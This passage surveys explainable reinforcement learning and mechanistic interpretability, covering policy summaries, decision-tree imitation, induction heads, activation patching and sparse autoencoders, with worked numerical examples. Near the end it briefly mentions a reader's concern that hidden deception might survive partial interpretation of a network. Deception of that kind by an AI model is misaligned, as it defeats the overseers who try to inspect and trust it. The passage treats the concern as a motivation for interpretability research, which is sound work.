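4. Add the new records to the old ones and return to step 2. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the best tree.

Step 3 matters because an imperfect copy ends up in situations that the network would have avoided. A tree trained only on the network's own games would have no examples of how to recover. To find the costly states, VIPER compares the value of the state under the network's policy with the Q-value of the worst action:

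w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

At the robot's junction, the weight is 6.2 − 2.6 = 3.6 with a cart in the corridor and 8 − 6.2 = 1.8 without one. A record of the junction with a cart is therefore twice as likely to enter the training sample as a record without one. In Pong, VIPER needed a tree with 769 nodes to achieve a perfect score, while an older method that treated all mistakes alike needed 7,967.

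The tree still only imitates the network, and the Pong network worked from images, while the tree received seven numbers, such as the ball's position and velocity. If the network had relied on something else on the screen, like the hint pixels in Greydanus and colleagues' experiment, the tree could not have shown it.

The tree and the network it imitates may fail in different situations. For a simplified version of Pong, VIPER produced a 31-node tree that matched the network's perfect score in testing. A verification program then found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the tree could move the paddle back and forth and miss. The original network did not have this fault, so someone who studied the tree to learn about the network would have been misled by it, and might also have missed faults the network did have.

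This matters less if the tree replaces the network, as Bastani and colleagues intended. They added a rule to the tree to fix the fault and proved that the repaired tree never loses the simplified game. The tree's decisions follow exactly from its rules, but *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that VIPER's trees can grow too deep for people to work through the decisions themselves.

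### Answering "why not?"

People often want to know why an agent did one thing instead of another. Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, answered this question with an action influence graph, a diagram whose arrows show how actions affect the variables of a game and how these variables affect each other. In their simplified version of StarCraft II, building barracks increases the number of barracks, so the agent can train more units and destroy more enemy units and buildings. The researchers drew the arrows by hand. During training, a program estimated an equation for each effect from the agent's recorded experience.

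Suppose a user asks why the agent built a supply depot instead of barracks. The program follows the arrows from each action to the final goals. It then uses the equations to estimate the conditions in which barracks would have been better, and compares them with the actual ones. In one example, the agent had one supply depot, and barracks would have made sense with three. The program puts only this difference and the goals into a prepared sentence, leaving out any steps in the middle of a long chain. Its answer is that it is more desirable to build a supply depot, to have more of them, because the goal is to destroy more units and buildings.

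Madumal and colleagues tested these answers on 120 people, divided into four groups. Participants watched clips of the agent, asked questions about them and then predicted its next action in eight new clips. A correct prediction earned two points and "I don't know" earned one, so a person who always answered "I don't know" would score 8. The average score was 10.9 with causal explanations, 9.0 with explanations that named a relevant variable, as in Khan and colleagues' method, and 8.5 with no explanations. The group given causal explanations scored significantly higher than either of the other two, but the fourth group, given a more detailed version of the causal explanations, did not. Trust in the agent did not differ significantly between groups.

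These results show that people learned something useful about the agent's behaviour, but not that the explanations gave the agent's reasons. The graph describes how the game works, and its equations come from what happened after each action. The explanation could therefore be the same for an agent that built a supply depot as part of a memorized opening sequence and one that built it in response to a shortage of depots.

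Madumal and colleagues checked whether the equations could predict the agent's next action. The predictions were correct 94.7% of the time in StarCraft II but only about 57% of the time in a walking task with continuous movements. Later, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023) presented a way to learn the arrows from data instead of having experts draw them. Someone must still divide the environment into suitable variables first, which is difficult when the input is screen pixels.

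### How little of this lies inside the network

The methods differ in what they explain, and none of them describes the computation between the network's input and its output.

| Method | What it takes from the agent | What it explains |
|---|---|---|
| Blur saliency map | Outputs for normal and blurred screens | Which parts of the screen affect the output |
| Reward decomposition | A Q-value for each reward type | Which gains and losses the agent predicts |
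| VIPER | Choices and Q-values | The rules of a tree that imitates the agent |
| Action influence graph | Records of play | What an action achieves in the game |

Reward decomposition comes closest to changing the agent's internal structure. In Anderson and colleagues' game, each type of reward had its own network. This gives each network's output a meaning, but how the network computes that output remains obscure.

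Researchers had practical reasons to explain decisions without examining the network's internals. Huber and colleagues point out that a method that needs only inputs and outputs works on any agent without adjustment, including one whose network the user cannot inspect. The intended audience also mattered. In 2016, Zahavy and colleagues recorded 512 activations from a network's last hidden layer in each of 120,000 game states. They mapped the states so that those with similar activations were close together, and found clusters that the agent entered and left at recognizable points, as if it had divided the game into subtasks. Greydanus and colleagues objected that such clusters mean little to people without a background in machine learning, and chose saliency maps partly for that reason.

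But Greydanus and colleagues also ran a small experiment inside their agents, which stored a memory of earlier screens in a vector of activations. The researchers shrank this vector by 1% at different moments and measured how much the agent's output changed. In Pong and Breakout, the output changed most just before the ball reached the paddle. They called the finding preliminary because the agent might be unusually sensitive to any disturbance at that moment.

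## Summarizing a whole policy for a human observer

Apart from VIPER, the methods above explain one decision at a time, and somebody has to pick the decision. But a person deciding whether to use an agent at all needs to know how it will behave in situations that have not come up yet. Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne (2018), in *Agent Strategy Summarization*, argued that existing methods did not address this problem. Nobody can watch an agent in every possible state, and people may not think of the states that matter. For example, an experienced driver judging a self-driving car may never have considered what it would do if a tyre exploded on the car in front. Amir and colleagues proposed showing people the agent's behaviour in a few carefully chosen states.

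A longer version, *Summarizing agent strategies* (Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne, 2019), defines the task formally. Given a simulator of the agent, choose k states and show the action that the agent takes in each:

T = {(s₁, a₁), …, (sₖ, aₖ)}

The number k is limited by the viewer's time and attention. Instead of fixing k, a designer can look for the shortest summary that meets some guarantee, such as covering every region of the state space. Which states to include depends on the viewer's purpose. Someone choosing between two search-and-rescue robots needs to see where they behave differently, while an operator who will work with one of them needs to see where it might fail.

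### Clips from the moments that matter

The simplest summary is a recording of the agent from the start until the viewer runs out of time. Most of it may be routine, such as a car standing in traffic for an hour. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, instead selected states in which the choice of action makes a large difference to the agent's future reward:

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

The delivery robot's junction has an importance of 3.6 with a cart in the corridor and 1.8 without one. These values equal its weights in VIPER because the value of a state is its highest Q-value if the agent always takes its best action. Earlier researchers had used this measure of importance to decide when one agent should advise another.

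HIGHLIGHTS builds its summary while the agent is running:

1. Let the agent act, and keep a record of its last 40 states and actions.
2. Calculate the importance of each new state.
3. Add the state to the summary if there is a free place. If the summary is full, replace its least important state, provided the new one is more important.
4. After ten more steps, save the 40 most recent states as a clip, so that the viewer sees what led up to the important state and what followed.
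5. Wait until 50 steps after the important state before considering another one, so that the clips do not overlap.

In their experiments, Amir and Amir ran each agent for 50 games and kept five clips. Because the most important states may all be alike, their second version, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares a new state with the most similar state in the summary instead of the least important one.

Suppose there is room for two clips and three states arrive, with importance 0.5, 12 and 10. The last two are nearly identical.

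| New state | Plain version keeps | Diverse version keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 12 | 0.5 and 12 | 0.5 and 12 |
| 10 (almost the same as 12) | 12 and 10 | 0.5 and 12 |

The plain version drops the least important state and shows almost the same thing twice. The diverse version compares the state scored 10 with the one scored 12 and discards the 10 because it is less important. This leaves room for a different situation, although the choice of action hardly matters there.

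The result depends on the order in which the states arrive. If the two similar states had come first, they would have filled both places, and the third would not have been important enough to replace either. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) later avoided this in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior* by recording the agent first. They then sorted all the recorded states by importance and went down the list, skipping any too similar to one already chosen.

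### A test with Ms. Pac-Man

To test whether these summaries help people judge an agent, Amir and Amir trained three agents to play a version of Ms. Pac-Man for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. The agents' average scores were 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826, so the researchers knew which agent was better in any pair.

Forty people recruited online saw summaries of two agents side by side, with the scores hidden. They chose the agent they would want to play on their behalf and earned 10 cents for each correct choice. Each person made nine choices, covering all three pairs of agents with three kinds of summary: HIGHLIGHTS, randomly chosen clips, and clips from the start of play.

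The odds of a correct choice were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with the opening clips, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The opening clips misled participants, apparently because the best agent took more risks early on and participants expected it to be caught. The advantage of HIGHLIGHTS over random clips was significant only when participants compared the agents with 400 and 2,000 games of training. Participants had trouble telling the agents with 200 and 400 games apart with any summary, and could easily distinguish those with 200 and 2,000 even with random clips.

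A second experiment, with 48 people, compared HIGHLIGHTS, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV and random clips. Both versions beat random clips, with the odds of a correct choice 3.1 and 5.2 times as high. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV also beat HIGHLIGHTS on the hardest pair, the agents trained on 200 and 400 games. When participants explained their choices for that pair, they often mentioned a clip in which ghosts caught the weaker agent. That clip may therefore account for much of the difference, and a different set of simulated games might not have included it.

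These experiments are good evidence that HIGHLIGHTS helps people pick the higher-scoring agent. They did not test whether people could predict what an agent would do next. Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. In the first experiment, HIGHLIGHTS improved choices between the agents trained for 400 and 2,000 games, but participants were no more confident with it than with random clips. Amir and Amir suspected that people who see only a short summary do not realize what it leaves out.

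### Examples that let a viewer work out the rest

HIGHLIGHTS makes no assumption about how viewers generalize from the clips. Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, had started from exactly this question. They modelled a passenger who watches a self-driving car and tries to infer what it is optimizing. The car's reward is a weighted sum of features, such as its distance from other cars and from its goal, and the passenger has to guess the weights θ. After seeing n examples of the car's driving, ξ₁ to ξₙ, the passenger's belief follows Bayes' rule:

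P(θ | ξ₁, …, ξₙ) ∝ P(θ) · P(ξ₁ | θ) · … · P(ξₙ | θ)

The algorithm repeatedly adds the example that most increases the passenger's belief in the true weights. Suppose a passenger thinks the car is equally likely to be aggressive or defensive. Watching it move into an empty lane doesn't change this belief, because both kinds of car would do the same. But if an aggressive car would cut in front of another car 90% of the time and a defensive one 10% of the time, seeing the car do so raises the passenger's belief that it is aggressive from 50% to 90%.

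A perfect observer, who could recognize the slightest departure from the best route, would need only one example to identify the car's weights. Real passengers are less exact, so Huang and colleagues tried several models of imperfect observers. In the most successful one, the observer rejects a set of weights only if those weights would have produced a visibly different path. People who saw examples chosen with this model were better at recognizing the car's driving in new situations than people who saw the single example (p = 0.025), but not significantly better than people who saw random examples (p = 0.23).

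Part of the explanation was that people generalized too readily. Those who had seen the car merge in front of another car but never behind one tended to think it would always merge in front. They did worse on cases where it merged behind than people who had seen neither kind of merge. Huang and colleagues therefore made the algorithm include every type of manoeuvre. People then did better with its examples than with random ones, but the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049) and came after many other comparisons. The number of examples did not affect people's performance.

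Inferring rewards from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) pointed out that people might do something simpler and expect the agent to repeat what it did in the most similar state they have seen. This is imitation learning, which involves no idea of a goal. Lage and colleagues made summaries for both kinds of observer and tested them on simulated observers in a grid world. The observers predicted 78% to 100% of the agent's actions on the test questions when the summary was made for their way of reasoning, and 11% to 22% when it was made for the other.

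They then tested 147 people, about half on the grid world and the rest on a simulator of HIV treatment, in which the agent decides whether to give each of two drugs. Participants studied a summary and then predicted nine actions in new states.

| | HIV treatment | Grid world |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who described imitation | 78% | 15% |
| Participants who described inferring rewards | One person | 27% |
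| Correct with the imitation summary | 45% | 38% |
| Correct with the reward-inference summary | 33% | 37% |
| Correct by guessing | 25% | 20% |

The match between summary and observer made a significant difference in the HIV task but none in the grid world. There, how people reasoned mattered more than which summary they saw. Those who described working out the agent's rewards were right 66% of the time, compared with 27% for those who described imitation. So the right model of the observer depends on the task, and even for a single task it may not fit everyone. Later work, such as *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), still assumed that people's reasoning resembles inverse reinforcement learning. Lage and colleagues' results suggest this assumption is safer for navigation than for an unfamiliar medical task.

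The accuracies are also low. Even with the better summary, participants in the HIV task were wrong more often than right, so they were far from able to reconstruct the policy.

### Where two agents disagree

Summarizing two agents separately can be a poor way to compare them. If both are good, they probably agree on which states are most important and act alike in them, so their summaries will look the same. *I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2022) presented an algorithm, DISAGREEMENTS, that looks for states where two agents would act differently.

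One agent plays while the program checks what the other would do in each state. When their choices differ, the program lets the second agent follow its own choices for a few steps, saves both paths, and then returns the second agent to the state where they disagreed. The agents later swap roles, because the one playing determines which states come up.

The program ranks the disagreements by where they lead. It rescales each agent's Q-values to between 0 and 1 to make them comparable. Then, for each path, it adds the two agents' values for the last state. The importance of the disagreement is the difference between the two sums. If the agents value the end of one path at 0.9 and 0.8 and the end of the other at 0.3 and 0.2, the importance is 1.7 − 0.5 = 1.2. If the agents overtake a lorry on different sides and end up in the same place, the importance is 0, however strongly they disagreed at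 the start.

Amitai and Amir tested the method on 74 people with three agents that play Frogger, a game in which a frog has to cross a busy road and a river. The agents' average scores were about 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000. In all three pairs, participants who saw disagreements identified the better agent significantly more often than those who saw HIGHLIGHTS clips. The HIGHLIGHTS group did badly even when the pair included the best agent, perhaps because one clip showed that agent hopping between logs, which people took for indecision.

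Disagreement summaries had a less clear advantage when 45 other people judged which of two driving agents gave more weight to a given goal, such as keeping its distance. They were significantly better for only one pair of agents, and this was mostly because the HIGHLIGHTS clips of one agent happened to show it only in the bottom lane. In both studies, participants were about equally confident and satisfied with the two kinds of summary, even though their accuracy differed greatly in Frogger.

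### Adding reasons to the clips

A clip shows what an agent did but not why, so Huber and colleagues laid saliency maps over clips to try to explain the agent's choices. They trained three Pac-Man agents with different rewards: one had the game's normal rewards, one was rewarded only for eating power pills, and one received an extra penalty when ghosts caught it. They showed 133 people clips chosen either by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV or at random, with or without saliency maps. Participants described each agent's strategy, selected the objects that mattered most to it, and judged which agents played better.

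Participants who saw the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips did better on both kinds of task and were more satisfied. Adding saliency maps made no significant difference in most cases, although there was some evidence that they helped people see what information an agent relied on. Huber and colleagues suggested that such detail may be hard to take in from a video.

Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, replaced the saliency maps with reward bars and the videos with still images. Participants had to work out an agent's priorities, such as whether a driving agent gave more weight to speed or to staying in the right-hand lane. The analysis included 127 people for the driving agents and 159 for Pac-Man.

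Reward bars improved people's answers in both games. HIGHLIGHTS clips beat random clips only in Pac-Man, and adding bars to states chosen by HIGHLIGHTS was no better overall than adding them to random states. The combination may have helped when rewards were close in value. For example, one driving agent earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. People answered 55% of questions about these two rewards correctly with both methods, compared with 44% for bars on random states, 26% for HIGHLIGHTS clips and 18% for random clips. However, the experiment couldn't reliably distinguish the 55% result from the 44% result.

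Septon and colleagues acknowledged that the task suited the bars. Participants had to say which rewards mattered to the agent, and the bars showed the rewards it expected. A task about how the agent behaves in unusual situations might have favoured the clips.

People who saw the bars gave better answers than those who watched HIGHLIGHTS videos, but they were no more confident or satisfied. A researcher who only asked participants for their opinions would have missed the benefit.

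### Summaries in words

Video summaries work for games and robots, but *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes them as unsuitable for agents such as personal assistants, whose inputs are not visual. Viewers also have to find the pattern in the clips for themselves. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) used a language model to find it instead.

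Their program runs an agent for 50 episodes in a small grid world and uses fixed rules to turn each observation and action into a sentence. It then sends the whole record to the language model GPT-4 Turbo, along with a description of the environment and a request to summarize the agent's policy. Because the answers vary, the program generates ten summaries, measures how similar they are in meaning, and selects the one fifth closest to the average as a compromise between general statements and specific detail.

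One of the agents had to find a key and unlock a door but could see only a three-by-three area. According to its summary, the agent reacted only to nearby objects and followed the right-hand wall until it met an obstacle. The summary for an agent that acted at random described unstructured behaviour, such as picking up keys and dropping them again.

Admoni and colleagues asked six graduate students who worked on reinforcement learning to watch about two minutes of video of an agent and write summaries. The language model's summaries covered 81% of the experts' points on average, with half marks for partial matches. The experts then checked the points they had not made, and by the same scoring 82% of the language model's points were correct. All the experts rejected the claim that an agent "frequently checks for walls in its path and adjacent tiles". These scores measure agreement with people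 who had watched a short video, so a mistake that looked plausible on the video would have counted as correct.

In a study with 192 people, 75.5% preferred the written summary to HIGHLIGHTS clips for understanding an agent's overall behaviour. But when participants had to match a summary to a video of the right agent, their accuracy did not differ significantly between the two kinds of summary on any of three questions. Readers of the text were significantly more confident on the question about the short-sighted agent. The paper's abstract says the written summaries matched or surpassed the clips on this task, but the results support only the claim that they matched them.

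Some participants liked the text because it explained why the agent did things. But the language model had seen only descriptions of what the agent observed and did, so any reason it gave was a guess from behaviour, as a viewer's would be, and readers may mistake it for a fact about the agent. GPT-4 Turbo is several generations behind the models of late 2026, which may make fewer mistakes. Researchers have since used language models to summarize the logs of other language models acting as agents. These logs are already text, so they need no captions.

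### Dangers that a summary leaves out

HIGHLIGHTS relies on the agent's own Q-values, including those for actions it never takes. Suppose the delivery robot can also reverse at the junction but hardly ever tried this in training, and its network gives reversing an arbitrary Q-value of −5. The importance of the junction is now 6.2 + 5 = 11.2 with a cart and 8 + 5 = 13 without one, so the empty corridor counts as the more important case. Huber and colleagues encountered this problem with Atari's version of Pac-Man, where some of the nine actions are redundant and agents ignore them. They instead measured the gap between the Q-values of the best and second-best actions, which returns the robot's values to 3.6 and 1.8.

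That correction does not help if the agent is wrong about a danger. Suppose the robot reaches the top of a staircase. Continuing along the corridor is worth 8, and taking the stairs leads to a fall worth −10, so the importance should be 18. But a closed door always blocked the stairs during training, and the network estimates their value at 7.5. HIGHLIGHTS therefore calculates an importance of 8 − 7.5 = 0.5 and ranks the junction with the cart above the staircase when choosing what to show.

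With these estimates, the robot stays in the corridor. If it instead valued the stairs at 8.5, it would take them and fall, but the importance would still be 0.5, so the summary could leave out a serious accident. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV might keep the clip, as it kept the state with importance 0.5 in the earlier example, but only if the robot reached the stairs while the summary still had room.

Amir and Amir recognized that weak agents might fail to identify the states that people would consider important. In their first experiment, participants significantly preferred HIGHLIGHTS to the other summaries only for the best of the three agents. One possible reason is that the two weaker agents had inaccurate Q-values, which would mean the method works worst for the agents that most need checking.

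Amir and colleagues suggested combining the importance scores of several agents. If a second robot had learned that the stairs are worth −10, the average importance would be (0.5 + 18) / 2 = 9.25, and the staircase would rank above the junction. This works only if at least one agent has learned about the danger. They also proposed asking people to program agents and looking at which situations their code treats separately. A programmer might well write a rule for stairs, even if no robot had ever used them.

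A summary can also miss rare situations, because it can include only states that came up in the simulation. A situation that occurs in one run out of 1,000 has only a 5% chance of appearing in 50 runs, the number Amir and Amir used. With 2,000 runs, as in Septon and colleagues' driving study, the chance rises to 86%.

More runs do not help if the simulator never produces the relevant situation. If every simulated corridor contains a cart, even a disagreement summary cannot distinguish the delivery robot that responds to carts from the one that always turns left. Amir and colleagues wanted users to be able to describe a situation and see what the agent would do in it, but this helps only if users think of the right situation, in this case a corridor without a cart.

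## How mechanistic interpretability became a field about language models

Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to set his work apart from saliency maps. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces the term's history and quotes Olah's recollections. Around 2020, machine learning research was still mostly about computer vision. At one leading conference that year, more than three times as many papers cited the main vision conference as cited any of the main language conferences. Researchers usually explained an image classifier by drawing a saliency map, and many of Olah's colleagues at Google Brain distrusted the results. One senior colleague dismissed all interpretability research because of saliency maps. Olah wanted such sceptics to see that his work was different and give it a second look.

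Atrey and colleagues had similar doubts about saliency maps of Atari agents and tested the maps by changing the game. Olah, who had moved to OpenAI, studied the network's weights instead.

### Features and circuits in an image network

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) drew on thousands of hours of studying individual neurons, mainly in InceptionV1, a network that labels photographs. The word "mechanistic" appears only in the author contributions note, which says that Olah began studying "the mechanistic implementations of neurons in terms of their weights" in 2018.

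"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" (2020) made three claims, which it called speculative. The first was that networks contain meaningful features, such as a curve or a dog's head, each corresponding to one neuron or a weighted combination of neurons. The second was that weights connect these features into circuits that carry out understandable computations. The third was that similar features and circuits form in different networks, though the paper had only anecdotal evidence for this.

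One of their circuits detects cars. A neuron in a middle layer responds to windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom, and the weights leading into it show this arrangement. Their best evidence came from neurons that detect curves. When they rotated an image, one neuron's response faded and the neuron for the next orientation began to respond. They also set the weights of a new curve detector by hand, based on their understanding of the circuit, and it behaved much like the original.

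Other neurons were harder to understand. One responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the weight between them could stand for 25 relationships. Olah and colleagues called such neurons polysemantic and regarded them as a major obstacle.

Olah and colleagues also proposed a different standard from that of DARPA's programme, which had judged explanations by whether they helped users. They wanted to study a network as biologists study an organism, and to make claims about it that experiments could refute. For example, someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will happen if its weights change.

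### The move to transformers

Several of these researchers moved to Anthropic and turned to language models. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) were the first to explicitly define mechanistic interpretability. They described it as reverse engineering and compared models to compiled programs, a comparison Olah developed further in 2022. They chose language models for safety reasons, because people were still discovering unexpected and sometimes harmful abilities in these models years after training.

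A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts the next one. In a transformer, the design behind GPT-3 and its successors, each token has its own long list of numbers, and every layer adds something to these lists. Components called attention heads copy information from one token's list to another's. Other components, called MLPs, process each list separately.

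Elhage and colleagues started with very small transformers, with at most two layers of attention heads and no MLPs. By comparison, GPT-3 has 96 layers, and MLPs hold about two-thirds of the weights in a standard transformer. A model with no heads can learn only which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". With one layer of heads, it can also use an earlier token. With two layers, the heads can form a circuit that repeats patterns. For example, if the text so far is "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the circuit predicts "sat".

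1. A head in the first layer gives each token a record of the token before it. The word "sat" now carries the information that "cat" preceded it.
2. At the second "cat", a head in the second layer searches for a token whose record says "cat", and finds "sat".
3. The second head copies "sat" to the output, which makes the model more likely to write "sat" next.

The head in the second layer is called an induction head. To test this account, Elhage and colleagues gave a model a random sequence of tokens three times in a row. The model could not have learned from ordinary text which token came next, but the induction heads still found the right one. Someone who looked only at the second head's attention pattern would have missed the first head's contribution.

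The researchers later fixed a bug in their software and found that two of the induction heads also relied on another head, which attends to several previous tokens. Their basic account of the mechanism still held, but even this tiny model was more complicated than they had thought.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, asked whether induction heads explain a much broader ability called in-context learning, in which language models use earlier text to predict later tokens better. They measured it by comparing a model's errors on the 50th and 500th tokens. They followed 34 transformers through training and ran more than 50,000 tests in which they disabled a head. In-context learning improved abruptly after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, just as induction heads formed. When the researchers changed the model's design so that induction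 heads formed at a different time, in-context learning improved at that time instead.

The tests on small models are good evidence that induction heads cause most of the in-context learning in those models. For large models, Olsson and colleagues had mainly correlations, so something else that develops at the same time could be responsible. They also had to identify the heads in these models by their behaviour, because the weights were too hard to analyse. Two years later, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) still wrote in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* that researchers knew relatively little about how these heads form and how much they vary.

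### Probes

When the weights are too hard to read, researchers can study activations. A probe tests whether a network's activations contain a particular piece of information. To find out whether a language model registers that the subject of a sentence is plural, a researcher would take four steps:

1. Run the model on many sentences and save the activations from one layer.
2. Label each sentence as having a singular or a plural subject.
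3. Train a simple classifier to predict the label from the activations, using most of the sentences.
4. Test the classifier on the rest.

A typical probe calculates a probability p from the vector of activations h:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Training sets the probe's weights w and b but does not change the model. The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

The delivery robot's single unit outputs 2 if there is a cart and 0 if not. A probe with w = 4 and b = −4 would give a cart a probability of 98% in the first case and 2% in the second. Now suppose the other robot, which always turns left, has the same unit, followed by a weight of 0. The probe would work equally well on this robot, although the cart has no effect on what it does. A successful probe shows that information is present, but finding out whether the network uses it takes another experiment.

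A probe can also give misleading results by learning to compute the answer itself. Saphra and Wiegreffe recall that many early probes appeared to extract more information from random numbers than from a trained network's activations. Researchers responded by adding proper baselines and using simpler probes.

### Activation patching

Activation patching tests whether an activation affects the output. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs of the same model:

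1. In the clean run, the model receives "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, it receives "The Colosseum is in".
3. In the patched run, it receives the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher replaces the activation of one component with its value from the clean run.

The model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. In each run, the researcher subtracts the score for "Rome" from the score for "Paris", and then calculates how much of the clean result the patch recovered:

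recovered fraction = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the difference is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 2.5 in the patched run. The recovered fraction is (2.5 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.75, so this one activation restored three-quarters of the model's preference for Paris. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) points out that the fraction can also fall below 0 or above 1. If the patched difference were −3.5, the fraction would be −0.25, meaning the activation pushed the model further towards Rome.

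Patching identifies only components whose activations differ between the two prompts. Both of these prompts call for a place as the answer, so a component that detects this would have the same activation in both, and patching it would change nothing. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) advises researchers to choose their prompts with this in mind. Comparing the Colosseum prompt with its Italian translation, for example, would show where the model represents the language of the text.

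The direction of the patch also affects which components seem to matter. Suppose either of two heads can supply the answer "Paris". If a researcher puts a corrupted activation into one of them during the clean run, the other still supplies the answer, so neither head seems to matter. Debrief's tests on the simulated pilot had the same limitation. Putting clean activations into the corrupted run reveals both heads, because each can restore the answer alone. But if the model needs both heads, restoring only one doesn't restore the answer, so the researcher has to corrupt them one at a time in the clean run instead.

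Heimersheim and Nanda warn that real models contain backup heads, which take over a task when another head fails. In one study they cite, the backup made up for about 70% of the loss, so the original head looked much less important than it was.

Zhang and Nanda found that results also depend on how the researcher corrupts the prompt. Earlier researchers had added random noise to the name of the landmark and concluded that GPT-2 XL recalls facts mainly in its early and middle layers. Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment on 145 pairs of prompts. With noise, the effect had a clear peak around layer 16, two to five times as high as when they swapped one landmark for another. They suspected that noise gives the model inputs unlike any it normally receives and so disrupts its computation, and they recommended swapping names. (Blurring an Atari screen had raised a similar worry.)

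Researchers also use patching to find larger circuits. GPT-2 small, an early and much smaller model, completes "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues had found that some of its heads detect the repeated name, others steer attention away from it, and "name mover" heads copy the other name to the output. When Zhang and Nanda patched one head at a time and measured the difference in scores, they found only one of the three name movers. They concluded that finding the whole circuit had required manual inspection and a finer form of patching, which follows the connection between two components. Researchers still use activation patching. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), for instance, uses it to study how language models recover from errors in their input.

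### Sparse autoencoders

A probe detects only what the researcher thought to look for, and patching a polysemantic neuron changes several things at once. Olah argued that this problem was central to mechanistic interpretability, because researchers can't understand a weight without knowing what the activations it connects represent, just as they can't understand a line of code such as y = x + 5 without knowing what x and y stand for.

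Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review*, set out the leading explanation for polysemantic neurons, the superposition hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. The combinations overlap and can interfere, but this does little harm if only a few features are active at a time.

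A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these features. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a longer list of feature values f, and its decoder turns f back into an approximation of x, written x̂. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the two parts as:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. Training adjusts the weights W and biases b to reduce a loss with two terms:

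L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalizes reconstruction errors. The second adds up the feature values, which favours using few features. The designer chooses λ to set the balance between the two terms.

Suppose two neurons represent three features: French text along the direction (1, 0), legal text along (−0.6, 0.8) and computer code along (−0.6, −0.8). The model reads a contract in English, and the two activations are (−1.2, 1.6). Neither number means much by itself. Assume that the autoencoder has learned the three directions, uses them in both its encoder and decoder, and has no biases. The encoder takes the dot product of the activations with each direction and gets −1.2, 2 and −0.56. ReLU turns these into 0, 2 and 0, so only the legal feature is active. The decoder returns 2 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (−1.2, 1.6), which equals the original activations. With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.2.

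An autoencoder that had learned the directions (−1, 0) and (0, 1) could also reconstruct the activations exactly, but it would need two features, with values of 1.2 and 1.6, and its loss would be 0.28. The penalty therefore pushes training towards the single direction for legal text. It also makes the autoencoder slightly underestimate the legal feature, because reducing the feature from 2 to 1.95 lowers the total loss to 0.1975. *Position* (2025), which argues for using sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, describes a version without the penalty that keeps only the K largest feature values and sets the rest to 0.

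Training does not label the features, so a researcher has to look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and guess what it represents. The researcher then has to test that guess the same way as a claim about a saliency map, for example by changing the feature and checking whether the output changes as expected.

By 2011, researchers were training sparse autoencoders on small images and finding features such as edges. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) applied them to the activations of a language model with about 70 million weights, and by mid-2024 researchers had extended the method to models with billions. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that some features never become active, some duplicate each other, and training the autoencoder again from a different random start can produce different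 features.

### Two communities studying the same models

When Olah's group turned to language models, other researchers had been analysing them for about five years. Saphra and Wiegreffe date this work to 2016, when researchers in natural language processing began to study what neural networks learn about the structure of language. They held the first BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018, and their field's main conference gave interpretability its own track in 2020. These researchers used probes, traced the attention of individual heads and looked for neurons that respond to particular concepts. By 2020 they also had a form of activation patching.

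The newcomers often came from outside language processing, and some from outside machine learning. Many were persuaded that language models could threaten humanity's survival and that understanding the models would reduce the danger. One reader expressed this concern early on in an online discussion of *Zoom In*, worrying that researchers might explain 95% of a network's weights and miss deception hidden in the other 5%.

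Until mid-2023, the newcomers shared most of their results on forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed formal publication because they feared it would speed up dangerous AI. As a result, many language researchers did not know the newcomers' community existed, and the newcomers may have assumed that these researchers were absent from the forums because they were not interested.

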